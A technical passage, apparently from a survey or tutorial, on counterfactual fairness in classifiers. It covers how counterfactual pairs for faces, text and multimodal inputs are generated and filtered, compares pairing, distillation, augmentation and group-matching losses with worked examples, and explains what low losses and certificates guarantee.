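Five annotators marked each pair as correct or incorrect, and a pair needed at least three "correct" votes to stay. Their guidelines listed nine sex-related features, including the brow ridge, the hairline and the Adam's apple, and required them to check that other features had not changed. They rejected 68% of the CelebA edits and 77% of the LFW edits. Jung and colleagues also used the editor to make training pairs, with settings that should keep the result closer to the original. They did not filter these pairs, so the share that would have passed is unknown.

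In CelebA, the annotators rejected 57% of the edits that started from a woman and 80% of those that started from a man. Because the original selection was balanced, about two thirds of the surviving pairs must start from a woman, so an average pair gap on CelebA-CF mostly reflects edits in that direction. For LFW, the paper gives rejection rates of 70% and 69%, but its totals imply 77%.

Five new annotators then did the second check on the surviving pairs, so the high percentages in the table describe the filtered datasets, not the editor. The figure for other attributes averages only blond hair, grey hair and smiling, because Jung and colleagues left out attributes that they considered too subjective or that the filtering had already dealt with. The annotators could also see the original labels on the screen, which may have encouraged them to agree. Checks like these are affordable, since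 all ten annotators together cost $360, at $18 an hour.

Many of the women in the photographs wear make-up, which the editor tended to remove when making a face look more masculine. Jung and colleagues do not consider make-up a sex characteristic, but they added it to the nine features in the guidelines so as not to lose pairs only because it had changed. A classifier that uses lipstick but not face shape can therefore still have a pair gap on these datasets. As with the kitchens earlier, whether this gap indicates unfairness depends on whether make-up is a descendant of the attribute or only a correlated cue.

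Jung and colleagues treated hair length as a correlated cue and edited 160 photographs by hand to test its influence separately. They painted strokes in the hair colour to lengthen the hair, or in the background colour to shorten it, and a diffusion model turned the strokes into a realistic picture. With separate pairs for sex and hair length, a developer can find out which the classifier responds to.

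### Editing embeddings

*Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents CLAIRE, which generates counterfactuals for numerical data rather than text or images, using a variational autoencoder. An encoder compresses a person's features and label into a vector H, and a decoder reconstructs them from H and the sensitive attribute A. The training loss penalises reconstruction error and differences in the distribution of H across values of A. Another version trains a second network to predict A from H and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. Once H contains no information about A, decoding H with a different value of A gives a counterfactual. CLAIRE averages 20 such decodings per person.

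This method follows the three steps of abduction, action and prediction, with learned networks in place of known equations. It assumes that nothing causes the protected attribute A. If selection into the dataset makes a cue G more common in one group, the penalty removes from the latent representation H the information about G that is correlated with A, and the decoder has to restore it from A. Changing A to produce the counterfactual then also changes G, although a correct counterfactual would leave G unchanged.

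Making H independent of A also does not determine which counterfactual is right. An autoencoder could learn either of the two earlier models of a standard normal X, because U is independent of A in both. Ma and colleagues tested CLAIRE on law-school and census tables and on synthetic data, so its performance on text or image embeddings is unknown.

A simpler method adds a fixed vector v to the embedding z, giving z′ = z + v. *CABIN* (Pang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) finds such vectors for models that place texts and images in a shared space. It embeds two descriptions that differ only in the attribute, such as "A photo of male nurse" and "A photo of female nurse", converts both into image embeddings with a small network, and takes the difference. *CABIN* uses these vectors to remove the attribute from image embeddings, but a developer could also use them to make pairs. The vector may include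 anything the model associates with the words "male" and "female", including stereotypes.

Pairs made in this way also carry little information. If the head is linear with weights w, the logit changes by the same amount for every example:

$$w \cdot (z + v) - w \cdot z = w \cdot v$$

A thousand pairs therefore impose the same condition on the head as one pair, namely that w · v should be close to zero.

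More elaborate edits depend on where an embedding lies within its group. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, use a method called MiMiC, which changes the embeddings of one group so that their mean and covariance match those of the other. In one dimension, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the edit from group 0 to group 1 is

$$h' = \mu_1 + \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}(h - \mu_0)$$

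If group 0 has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and group 1 has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, a value of 2 in group 0 becomes 5 in group 1, because both are one standard deviation above their group's mean. Keeping everyone's relative position amounts to assuming ρ = 1 in the earlier example, which we cannot confirm from the data.

Avitan and colleagues then turn the edited embedding back into text, so that people can read what changed. An inversion model generates a text, embeds it, compares the result with the target embedding and corrects the text, repeating this up to 20 times. When they applied the method to short biographies, annotators took 82% of the women's biographies to be about men, up from 3% before the edit, and 86% of the men's to be about women, up from 10%.

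Other content changed too. In one biography, a male lawyer in Florida became "Ms.", the dates of an award changed from 2017–2018 to 2016, and family law appeared among the practice areas. Biographies of doctors often lost the title "Dr." and gained "Ms" instead. The inversion alone causes some of the damage. When Avitan and colleagues trained a profession classifier on biographies that had gone through the inversion without any change of gender, its accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 86.4% for the originals. It would therefore be better to pair an edited biography with its unedited reconstruction than with the original, so that both texts have gone through the inversion.

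Erasing the attribute does not reliably produce a neutral text. Avitan and colleagues also used LEACE, which makes an attribute undetectable to linear classifiers while changing the embeddings as little as possible. After erasure, the share of women's biographies that annotators read as male rose from 11% to 66%.

### Editing a person's words, voice and face together

In the depression classifier described earlier, the transcript, voice and face vectors can all carry the speaker's sex. If its head were linear, an edit of all three would change a logit by

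$$w_t \cdot \Delta t + w_v \cdot \Delta v + w_f \cdot \Delta f$$

where the subscripts stand for text, voice and face, and Δ for the change in each vector. Suppose the three terms are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5. Editing only the transcript gives a pair gap of 0.1, while editing everything gives 1.2. A penalty on transcript edits alone could reduce the 0.1 to zero and leave the other 1.1 untouched.

Multimodal classifiers can depend heavily on one type of input. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests an attribution method on classifiers that rely mainly on images or mainly on text. The method attributes 87.7% of the influence to images in the first case and 88.5% to text in the second. Swapping gendered words would reveal little about whether a classifier that relies mainly on images treats men and women differently.

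A partial edit may also change a different attribute from the one intended. Suppose a woman says "my husband" in the interview, and a word-swapping program changes this to "my wife". Her voice and face don't change, so the edit has changed her apparent sexual orientation instead of her sex. In other cases, the words, voice and face contradict each other. The contradiction itself may change a nonlinear head's output, since few people in the training data have such a mismatch.

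The main test should therefore edit all the channels consistently. Editing one channel at a time still helps show where an effect comes from, and it can reveal effects that cancel out in the full edit. If the terms above were 0.5, −0.5 and 0, the full edit would show no gap. Shifting the joined embedding towards the other group changes every channel at once, but nobody can watch or listen to the result to check it.

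### Accepting a set of pairs

Before using a set of pairs, a developer should draw a random sample from each generator and check the following:

- **The attribute has changed.** Annotators should judge the edited version without seeing the original or its labels.
- **Everything that should stay has stayed.** This includes the feature that the classifier predicts and known correlated cues, even those that are tedious to label.
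- **Both members have the same correct label.** Asymmetric pairs belong in a separate test set, where the outputs should differ.
- **Disputed features get separate treatment.** If people disagree about make-up, for example, one set of pairs can change it and another can keep it.
- **The generator has few side effects.** Running it without changing the attribute shows how much the processing alone affects the output.
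- **Rejections do not distort the set.** The developer should report rejection rates for each group and direction, and reweight the surviving pairs if necessary.
- **All channels agree.** The words, voice, face and any caption should describe the same person.
- **The test pairs go beyond the training pairs.** They should include unfamiliar identity terms and, if possible, come from a different generator. Otherwise, a classifier may pass by ignoring the words on one list or the marks that one image editor leaves.

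## Writing the loss and choosing where it acts

With pairs in hand, a developer has to decide how to measure the difference between their outputs, and at what point in the network. Most pairing losses use the same training step:

1. Take a batch of labelled examples and make an altered version x′ of each example x.
2. Run both members of each pair through the same network with the same weights.
3. Compute the classification loss on the originals and the penalty on the differences within the pairs.
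4. Multiply the penalty by λ, add it to the classification loss, and adjust the weights to lower the total.

### Pairing logits

Garg and colleagues call their version counterfactual logit pairing. If s(x) is the logit for example x and ℓ is the classification loss, the objective is

$$\sum_x \ell(s(x), y) + \lambda \sum_x \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,|s(x) - s(x')|$$

The expectation covers all the altered versions of x. Computing it in full would be slow, so Garg and colleagues draw one version at random at each step, which gives the right penalty on average. To exempt toxic comments, they restrict the second sum to non-toxic ones.

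Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow introduced logit pairing in 2018 as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool the classifier. An attacker looks for the worst change, but Garg and colleagues pick a replacement word at random, so their penalty controls the average logit gap rather than the largest. If a comment has 34 possible replacements, and one shifts the logit by 6.8 while the others leave it unchanged, the average gap is only 0.2.

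Using logits rather than probabilities also affects which pairs are penalized most. Logits of 6 and 9 correspond to probabilities of 0.998 and 0.9999, so the logit penalty is 3, while a penalty on probabilities would be about 0.002. Logits of −0.2 and 0.2 give a logit penalty of only 0.4, even though they fall on opposite sides of a 0.5 probability cut-off. A logit penalty can therefore be larger for confident pairs with the same decision than for pairs with different decisions. A network can also lower the penalty by halving all its logits, which halves every gap without changing any decision. Only the classification loss counteracts this, because it rewards confidence in correct answers.

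Jung and colleagues use squared distances instead:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert h(x_i) - h(x_i') \rVert^2$$

Here h(x) can be the vector of logits or a feature vector from an earlier layer. Under the squared loss, a pair with a gap of 4 counts sixteen times as much as a pair with a gap of 1, compared with four times under the absolute penalty. If the generator occasionally makes a very bad edit, the squared loss gives that edit more influence than the absolute penalty does.

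### What the penalty does to a linear head

For a frozen encoder and a linear head, we can work out exactly what the squared loss penalises. Let Δ = z′ − z be the difference between the two embeddings of a pair, and w the head's weights. The logit changes by w·Δ, so the average squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}[(w^\top \Delta)^2] = w^\top \mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]\, w = w^\top M w$$

The matrix M depends only on the encoder and the pair generator. If the generator never moves embeddings in some direction, M is zero in that direction and the penalty does not depend on the head's weight there. For example, if embeddings have 768 dimensions and the edits move them only within a 10-dimensional subspace, the penalty does not constrain the head in the other 758 dimensions.

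Take an embedding with just three coordinates: a task signal t, an attribute cue a and a correlated cue g. Code a and g as −1 or 1. A correct edit flips a and leaves the rest alone, so Δ is (0, 2, 0) or (0, −2, 0), and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 0&4&0\\ 0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w^\top M w = 4w_a^2$$

If the weights are (1, 0.5, 0.8), the penalty is 4 × 0.25 = 1. It would still be 1 if the weight on g were 8 instead of 0.8.

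The absolute penalty is 2|w_a| in this example and is unaffected by the same directions as the squared penalty, but it can shrink the weight to exactly zero. Suppose the classification loss, as a function of w_a alone, is ½(w_a − 1)², so ordinary training would give a weight of 1. With the squared penalty, the best weight is 1/(1 + 8λ), which is 0.2 at λ = 0.5 and never reaches zero. With the absolute penalty, it is 1 − 2λ until λ reaches 0.5, and zero from then on.

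Shrinking one weight can also enlarge another. The cues a and g tend to occur together, so the head can partly replace one with the other. Say their correlation is 0.8, and that the classification loss rises by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_a^2 + d_g^2 + 2 \times 0.8\, d_a d_g\right)$$

when the two weights move by d_a and d_g from their ordinary values of 0.5 and 0.8. A strong penalty pushes the weight on a to zero, so d_a = −0.5. The loss is then lowest at d_g = 0.4, and the weight on g grows from 0.8 to 1.2. Something similar happened to the face classifiers of Jung and colleagues, which became more sensitive to hair length after training with the pairing loss.

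### When the editor changes the correlated cue too

Now suppose that the editor flips g along with a in a share p of the pairs, as an image editor might if it usually shortened the hair when making a face look masculine. Both cues move in the same direction, so Δ is (0, 2, 2) or its negative in these pairs. The penalty becomes

$$4\left[(1-p)\,w_a^2 + p\,(w_a + w_g)^2\right]$$

With the weights above and p = 0.25, it rises from 1 to 2.44. The extra penalty discourages the head from using g. Some developers will want this, but it goes beyond counterfactual fairness, because a correct counterfactual leaves g unchanged. If g is a legitimate predictor, the extra penalty lowers accuracy without improving counterfactual fairness.

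Such an editor also introduces an error in the weight on a. If w_g stays at 0.8, the penalty is lowest at w_a = −p·w_g = −0.2 rather than zero. A head with these weights uses the attribute cue in the opposite direction to compensate for g, and a correct edit would still change its logit by 0.4. The problem is worse at p = 1, where any head with w_a = −w_g has no penalty, so a developer who trained and tested with this editor would see a pair gap of zero.

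Ma and colleagues give an example in which the causal model is at fault. Race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects the kind of car a person buys. A linear predictor of salary uses education, car and race, with weights W₁, W₂ and W_S. A one-unit change in each variable causes a one-unit change in the next, so changing race should change the prediction by W₁ + W₂ + W_S. If the modeller reverses the arrow between salary and car, the car stays fixed in the counterfactual and the penalty is only |W₁ + W_S|. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.5, the penalty is zero, but the true change is 0.4.

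### Distilling from a teacher

Jung and colleagues designed counterfactual knowledge distillation to stop the classifier from shifting its reliance to g. Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Here the teacher processes both members of each pair, and the average of its two output vectors becomes the target for both of the student's outputs. If the student's outputs are h and h′ and the target is T, the loss for one pair is

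$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert h - T\rVert^2 + \lVert h' - T\rVert^2\right) = \left\lVert \tfrac{h+h'}{2} - T \right\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert h - h'\rVert^2$$

As the right-hand side shows, distillation already contains the squared pairing loss, at a quarter of its usual weight. The other term pulls the pair's average output towards the teacher's. For example, if the teacher gives 2 and 0 for a pair, the target is 1. A student that gives 1.5 and 0.5 has the right average, so its loss of 0.25 comes entirely from the gap between its two outputs. A constant output has zero pairing loss but a high distillation loss, because the targets differ from person to person.

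The full objective adds this term, weighted by μ, to cross-entropy and an ordinary pairing loss. The squared gap then has a total weight of λ + μ/4.

Averaging removes only what the edit changes. For a linear teacher in the three-coordinate example, a's contribution cancels but g's remains, so the student learns the teacher's reliance on g. Jung and colleagues use an ordinary classifier as the teacher because they expect it to rely mainly on the attribute cue, and so to put less weight on g than a classifier trained with the pairing loss would. On their synthetic images, this held only when a and g were strongly correlated. Training the teacher on data in which g is balanced across groups would be safer, but it requires labels for g.

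### Adding the pairs to the training data

A developer can instead add each altered example to the training set with its original's label, rather than penalising differences between outputs. Garg and colleagues call this counterfactual augmentation. It adds ℓ(s(x′), y) to the objective, so training moves both outputs towards the label without comparing them. If the label is positive and the logits are 4 and 1, the classification losses are both fairly small (0.02 and 0.31) despite the gap of 3 between the logits. Further training raises both logits but may not close the gap.

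With a linear head and perfect edits, augmentation removes the weight on a. Once every example appears with both values of a, the attribute cue no longer helps predict the label. Reversing the sign of w_a then leaves the average loss unchanged, and because cross-entropy is convex in the weights, setting w_a to zero gives a loss at least as low. Augmentation has no λ to tune, but it also gives no control over how far to reduce the weight, and it does not discourage the use of g. The result is not guaranteed for a deep network, because the loss is not convex in its weights.

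Unlike augmentation, a pairing penalty needs no labels, so it can use unlabelled text or photographs and doesn't copy labelling errors onto new examples. Both approaches assume that the correct answer is the same for both members of a pair.

A loss described as a consistency penalty may turn out to be augmentation. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *FairVLM*, work on a network that outlines parts of the eye in medical images, guided by a text prompt about the patient. A language model rewrites each prompt, and part of the training is meant to make the outlines consistent across versions. In the training algorithm, the term for k rewritten prompts is

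$$L_{\text{CPR}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left[\text{Dice}(y, \hat{y}_i) + \text{BCE}(y, \hat{y}_i)\right]$$

where ŷ_i is the outline that the network produces from prompt i, and y is the correct one. Dice measures overlap, and BCE is cross-entropy applied to each pixel. The formula compares every outline with the correct one and never with the outline from another prompt. Sharing the label is reasonable here, because the image doesn't change and so neither does the correct outline. However, the rewriting can change age, sex and medical wording together. One prompt about a 56-year-old woman with "optic nerve head drusen" becomes a prompt about a 76-year-old man with "optic disc drusen". If the network treats the two differently, the cause could be any of these changes.

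Another option is to build the equality into the input. In *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023) compute a person's counterfactual features and give the predictor a symmetric function of both versions, such as their average, together with the inferred background variables. In the three-coordinate example, averaging (t, 1, g) and (t, −1, g) gives (t, 0, g), whichever version is the original. Any head trained on this input is exactly counterfactually fair if the causal model is correct. They point out that penalties and augmentation don't guarantee this. However, the system must construct a counterfactual for every new person. If it uses an image editor, the guarantee also requires that editing a photograph and then editing it back restores the original, which is unlikely.

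### Matching groups instead of pairs

Some losses compare the embeddings of two groups of real people, so they need labels for A but no edited examples. Di Stefano and colleagues include a simple version, the squared difference between the groups' average scores. If a is the attribute itself and g has a correlation of 0.8 with it, the groups' average embeddings differ by (0, 2, 1.6). Applied to logits, the penalty would then be (2w_a + 1.6w_g)². It acts along the direction in which the groups differ, whereas the pairing loss acts along the direction in which an edit moves a person.

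Groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways, so many methods compare whole distributions. One version of Ma and colleagues' autoencoder does this with the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference between the groups' averages over a large family of smooth functions. The other version uses the network that predicts A as an adversary, and training alternates between improving that network and changing the encoder to make it fail. *FairMed-VLM*, a recent example of group matching, fine-tunes vision-language models for diagnosis. It aligns the moments of the groups' embeddings, such as means and variances, within each diagnosis, and adds a contrastive loss that works across groups.

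Matching all the embeddings of two groups gives both groups the same distribution of predictions, and hence demographic parity. If the embeddings are instead matched within each label, separately for people with and without the disease, this allows the predictions to reflect a real difference in how common the disease is in each group.

Neither version ensures that the two members of a pair get equal outputs. In the earlier standard normal example, an encoder that outputs X matches the groups perfectly, but under one of the two causal models a person whose embedding is 1.5 has a counterfactual embedding of −1.5. The groups can also differ in g even when the two members of every pair have identical embeddings.

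The choice of distance determines whether the loss is zero when two groups have the same distribution. In *Fairness and Explainability*, Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023) define their loss as the average distance between members of different groups who have the same label. If the distance is squared, two groups that both follow a standard normal distribution have an average of 2. The loss can only reach zero if everyone with the same label has the same embedding. Their main experiments use the sliced Wasserstein distance, which is zero for identical distributions because it projects both groups onto many lines and compares the sorted values on each. Their formula matches people within each label, but the printed algorithm compares the two whole groups.

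### Penalising attributions, and two losses called CFA

An attribution method estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The "Counterfactual Fairness Algorithm" of Chiang and colleagues uses integrated gradients, which add up the output's sensitivity to a feature along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one. With a linear head and a baseline of zero, feature j contributes w_j z_j. They give no formula for the penalty on features that are both important and correlated with A. One that fits the description is

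$$L_{\text{attr}} = \sum_j r_j\, |w_j z_j|$$

where r_j is the absolute correlation between feature j and A. If t is uncorrelated with A, this comes to |w_a| + 0.8|w_g| in the three-coordinate example. Unlike a pairing loss with correct edits, it therefore penalises the correlated cue almost as much as the attribute cue.

Such a penalty also depends on the choice of coordinates. Replacing t and a with (t + a)/√2 and (t − a)/√2 preserves the information, but both new coordinates have a correlation of about 0.71 with A. A head that uses only t, with a weight of 1, makes the same predictions after this change, but its penalty rises from 0 to 0.71. An encoder's coordinates seldom correspond to single concepts, so this penalty may well suppress useful signals. The pairing penalty wᵀMw doesn't change when the axes rotate.

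Chiang and colleagues say that their method takes its inspiration from Zhao and colleagues, whose algorithm is also called CFA. In that paper, however, the letters stand for "Comprehensive Fairness Algorithm", and the loss does something different. At each step, an explanation method finds the most important feature for each example and masks it, and the encoder produces embeddings with and without the mask. The loss is

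$$L_{\text{exp}} = D(H_0, H_1) + D(H_0^m, H_1^m)$$

where H₀ and H₁ are the two groups' embeddings, the superscript m marks the masked versions, and D is a distance. Zhao and colleagues want explanations to be equally good for both groups. They judge an explanation by how much accuracy falls when the supposedly important feature is missing, so they bring the groups together both before and after masking. Correlation with A does not enter the formula, and attributions serve only to choose what to mask.

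Neither algorithm compares a person with a counterfactual version of that person, and neither does the "counterfactual fairness" regularisation of Di Stefano and colleagues. At each step, their method regresses the model's scores on A and on the propensity score, a person's estimated probability of belonging to the group given the other features. It then penalises the coefficients that involve A. When comparing published results, it helps to check the formulas before treating two of these losses as the same method.

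### Logits, embeddings or attention

A penalty on the logits constrains only those differences between an input and its counterfactual that the head uses. Penalizing the embeddings also constrains differences that the head ignores. This is useful if several heads will share the encoder or someone may later train a new head, but it can remove information without benefiting the current classifier.

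Every head gives both members of a pair the same logits if their embeddings are identical, but embeddings that are merely close don't guarantee close logits. The gap can be as large as the length of w times the length of Δ, so a distance of 0.1 allows a gap of 3 if w has length 30. When the encoder is trainable, training can reduce the squared feature penalty by a factor of 100 without changing any predictions, by dividing all the embeddings by 10 and multiplying the head's weights by 10. Rescaling every embedding to length one prevents this, as does using cosine distance, which ignores length. Ma and colleagues mention cosine distance as an option for the pairing loss in their predictor.

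Dong and Quan (2026), in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, argue for acting earlier in the network. In preliminary experiments, they found that penalising predictions enforced fairness but greatly reduced accuracy, which they attribute to the restriction on all the layers up to the output. They instead penalise changes in attention, the weights with which a transformer combines its inputs. If α(x) is the column of first-layer attention weights that belongs to the sensitive feature, and x^(c) is the same record with that feature set to category c, the penalty over C categories is

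$$L_{\text{CAR}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \lVert \alpha(x) - \alpha(x^{(c)}) \rVert^2$$

They had to redesign the transformer for this to work. In a standard transformer, information about the attribute can bypass the attention weights, so equal attention does not ensure equal predictions. They removed the connection that carries inputs around the attention step and the separate transformations that usually precede it. A developer with a ready-made text or image encoder can't easily do the same. Their data are also tables, and their counterfactual changes only the column that records the attribute, whereas a photograph has no such column.

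### Choosing the modality

In the depression classifier of Chiang and colleagues, the penalty could act on the logits, on the joined vector of 512 numbers, or on the text, voice and face vectors separately. If the three contributions to a full edit cancel, as in the earlier case of 0.5, −0.5 and 0, a penalty on the logit is zero. Squaring the contributions separately gives

$$(w_t \cdot \Delta t)^2 + (w_v \cdot \Delta v)^2 + (w_f \cdot \Delta f)^2 = 0.5$$

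The logit penalty is enough if all three recordings are always available. If the microphone fails and the system replaces the voice vector with zeros, the cancellation disappears and the classifier has a gap of 0.5. The separate penalty protects against this but also penalizes harmless cancellations.

The squared distance between two joined vectors is the sum of the squared distances in text, voice and face. If an edit moves the text vector by 10 and the other two by 1 each, text accounts for 100 of the total of 102, and training will mostly reduce the movement in text. The size of a movement is a poor guide to its influence on the decision, so it makes sense to put the three vectors on a common scale first.

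CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space, needs a different treatment because it has no separate head. To decide whether a photograph shows a nurse or a doctor, it compares the image's embedding with those of "a photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a doctor", so the text embeddings act as the weights w. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, show that correcting only the image embeddings or only the text embeddings damages the match between them. Suppose an image of a female nurse and its caption both have the embedding (1, 1), where the coordinates stand for occupation and sex, so their cosine similarity is 1. Removing sex from the caption alone changes its embedding to (1, 0) and lowers the similarity to 0.71, but removing sex from the image as well brings the similarity back to 1.

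Zhang and colleagues keep CLIP frozen and train a small module whose output they subtract from both kinds of embedding. For each text t, such as "A photo of a female person", they make a counterpart t′ with the other sex. The text loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid t)\, \log \bar{p}(v \mid t^*)$$

Here v runs over recently used images, p contains the original CLIP's similarities between t and these images, expressed as probabilities, and p̄ contains the corrected ones. t* is either t or t′, with equal probability. If both texts occur equally often in training, each is trained toward its own original similarities and those of its counterpart, so the loss is lowest when the corrected similarities equal the average of the two. The original CLIP is in effect the teacher, much as in counterfactual knowledge distillation.

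The method does not use counterparts for images, because Zhang and colleagues considered generating them too resource-intensive and too unreliable. The image loss only penalises changes in a corrected image's similarities to the texts, so on its own it is lowest when the module removes nothing. To prevent this, a further loss aligns what the module subtracts from an image with what it subtracts from the matching text. It expresses each subtracted part as a set of similarities to recent examples of the same kind and penalises differences between the two sets. The result for images therefore depends on how well the texts describe the attribute. This is a limitation because Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP's image and text embeddings contain different biases. For example, the images had a significant association between sex and career, while the texts had one between sex and science.

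### Freezing or tuning the encoder

With a frozen encoder, the distance between the two embeddings of a pair is fixed, so the loss has to act on the logits or on a trainable layer after the encoder. Training takes little compute because the developer can calculate all the embeddings once and store them. The developer can also calculate the matrix M before training and use it to look for directions in which the generator never moves the embeddings. If hand-made edits of hair length shift the embedding in such a direction, the pairing loss will not discourage the use of hair length.

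Tuning the encoder lets the network lower the penalty by making Δ smaller, as well as by reducing the head's weights, since either shrinks the gap w·Δ. A smaller Δ can help when the head cannot separate the attribute from the task signal, but it affects every input, as happened with the identity words in Garg and colleagues' toxicity filter. Each training step also needs another encoder pass for every altered version of an example. The number of versions multiplies with several attributes, so a loss covering all combinations of two sexes and five religions would need nine counterfactuals per example. Drawing one of them at random, as in logit pairing, keeps this to two passes per example.

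A small trainable module on top of a frozen encoder is a compromise. It can remove a difference before the embeddings reach the head, while the developer can still use stored embeddings and the encoder stays unchanged for other tasks. However, the module cannot recover distinctions that the encoder has lost. If the encoder gives "That's so gay" nearly the same embedding whether it is an insult or a quotation in a complaint about bullying, no later layer can reliably treat the two differently.

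## What a low loss guarantees for individuals and for groups

After training with a pairing loss, a developer usually has one summary number, the average gap over a set of test pairs. This average supports a fairly precise conclusion about pairs of the same kind, but much less can be concluded from it about other edits and other heads. What it implies for groups depends on the causal graph.

### From the average gap to single pairs

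Suppose the predicted probabilities for the two members of a pair differ by 0.05 on average. If D is the gap for one pair, Markov's inequality limits how often D can reach a threshold c:

$$\Pr(D \ge c) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[D]}{c}$$

If the average gap is 0.05, at most 0.05/0.5 = 10% of pairs can have a gap of 0.5 or more. The share reaches 10% when a tenth of the pairs have a gap of exactly 0.5 and the rest have none. If the average squared gap is 0.01, at most 0.01/0.5² = 4% of pairs can have a gap of 0.5 or more.

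Small gaps can still change decisions. If every pair had scores of 0.475 and 0.525, the average gap would be only 0.05, but at a cut-off of 0.5 the decision would change within every pair. A low average can also conceal a badly treated group. With 50 identity terms that each account for 2% of the pairs, the classifier could have the largest possible gap of 1 for two terms and none for the other 48, and the average would be only 0.04.

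Markov's inequality applies to the true average, which a small test set measures imprecisely. The filtered CelebA-CF dataset has 230 pairs. If the average gap on 230 independent pairs is 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.13 for the true average, and Markov's inequality then allows up to 26% of pairs to have a gap of 0.5 or more. Counting the pairs with gaps that large gives a tighter limit. If none of the 230 pairs has one, the true share is below about 1.3% with 95% confidence. Markov's inequality is mainly useful to readers who have only a published average.

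### Edits outside the test set

These limits hold for one generator, applied to data like the test data, and do not extend to new identity terms. A new term may move the embedding in a direction in which no training edit moved it, and the pairing loss does not constrain the head there. Suppose the known terms shift an embedding by (0, 2, 0) and a new one shifts it by (0, 2, 1). A head with weights (1, 0, 3) has a gap of 0 for the known terms and 3 for the new one. The limits also do not extend to cues that the generator misses, such as a speaker's voice when the generator edits only the transcript.

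A score that changes little or not at all when one attribute is edited can change much more when several are edited together. A classifier might score a person at 0.2, and still at 0.2 after an edit of sex alone or religion alone, but at 0.9 after both edits. If no single edit ever changes a score by more than 0.05, even when the example has already been edited, three edits together can still change it by as much as 0.15.

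### Attributes that remain in the embedding

With a frozen encoder, training on the pairing loss changes only the head, not the embedding. In the earlier example with coordinates for a task signal, an attribute cue and a correlated cue, a head with weights (1, 0, 0) has no pair gap, but a head with weights (0, 1, 0) recovers the attribute perfectly from the same embedding. A low loss therefore applies only to the head it was measured on, and a developer who reuses the stored embeddings for a new classifier has to apply the pairing loss again.

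Some methods provide guarantees for additional classifier heads trained on the embedding. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) leaves the attribute in the embedding but prevents a logistic classifier from using it. Because logistic regression is convex, training finds the best logistic classifier and so shows the most that any logistic classifier could extract. Training a deeper network as an adversary doesn't reliably establish this limit, because it may miss the best solution.

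*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) aims to cover every head. If φ is the encoder, τ a head and Δ_DP the demographic parity gap, the encoder is ε-fair when

$$\sup_{\tau} \Delta_{\text{DP}}(\tau, \phi) \le \varepsilon$$

The training algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, an encoder on which no head can have a parity gap above ε. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance that no head, even one built to discriminate, can have a parity gap above 0.05. This guarantee covers approval rates and does not limit the pair gap. It also prevents any later head from reflecting a real difference between the groups that is larger than 0.05.

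A guarantee may also concern usefulness rather than fairness. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits each embedding into a part that encodes the attribute and a part at right angles to it, then shrinks the attribute part by an amount that balances leakage against lost information. If the two parts have lengths 0.6 and 0.8, the formula in the supplement shrinks the attribute part to about 0.24, and the new embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the old one. The proofs limit how far the embedding can move. But the attribute part keeps its direction, so if a single direction encodes sex, a probe that uses only the sign of the component along it works as well as before.

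### Certificates for individual fairness

Individual fairness requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly, and counterfactual pairs are one way to define "similar". A certificate covers every edit in an infinite set, which testing a finite number of pairs cannot do.

Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, present LASSI, a method that produces certificates for photographs. It works as follows:

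1. An invertible generative model called Glow turns a photograph into a latent vector z. The developer chooses a direction v for the attribute, for example the average latent vector of photographs with the attribute minus the average of those without it. All points z + tv with |t| ≤ ε count as similar to the original.
2. Training pulls the representations of these points together. At each step, it samples ten of them and penalises the largest distance from the original's representation.
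3. A procedure called center smoothing adds random noise and computes a radius d₁. With probability at least 99%, the smoothed representations of all the similar points lie within d₁ of the original's.
4. The classifier takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the representation. The size of the majority determines a radius d₂ within which the vote cannot change, with probability at least 99.9%.
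5. If d₁ is less than d₂, the photograph gets a certificate. Every similar photograph then receives the same classification, with probability at least 98.9%.

The radius in step 4 comes from the formula

$$d_2 = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where σ is the size of the noise, p_A is a lower limit on the winning class's share of the vote, p_B is an upper limit on any other class's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 2.5 and shares of 99% and 1%, d₂ is about 5.8.

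Peychev and colleagues trained classifiers to detect smiles in CelebA photographs and tried to certify 312 test images. With pale skin as the sensitive attribute, they certified 98.0% of the images, compared with 0.6% after ordinary training and 12.2% after augmentation with similar images. Accuracy hardly changed, at 85.9% compared with 86.3% after ordinary training. They certified 86.5% when skin, age and hair colour varied together, and 70.6% when only skin varied but the images were larger.

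A missing certificate is not evidence of unfair treatment. The ordinary classifiers gave the same classification to the original image and both ends of the range for pale skin in 78.4% of cases, although almost none of these images qualified for a certificate.

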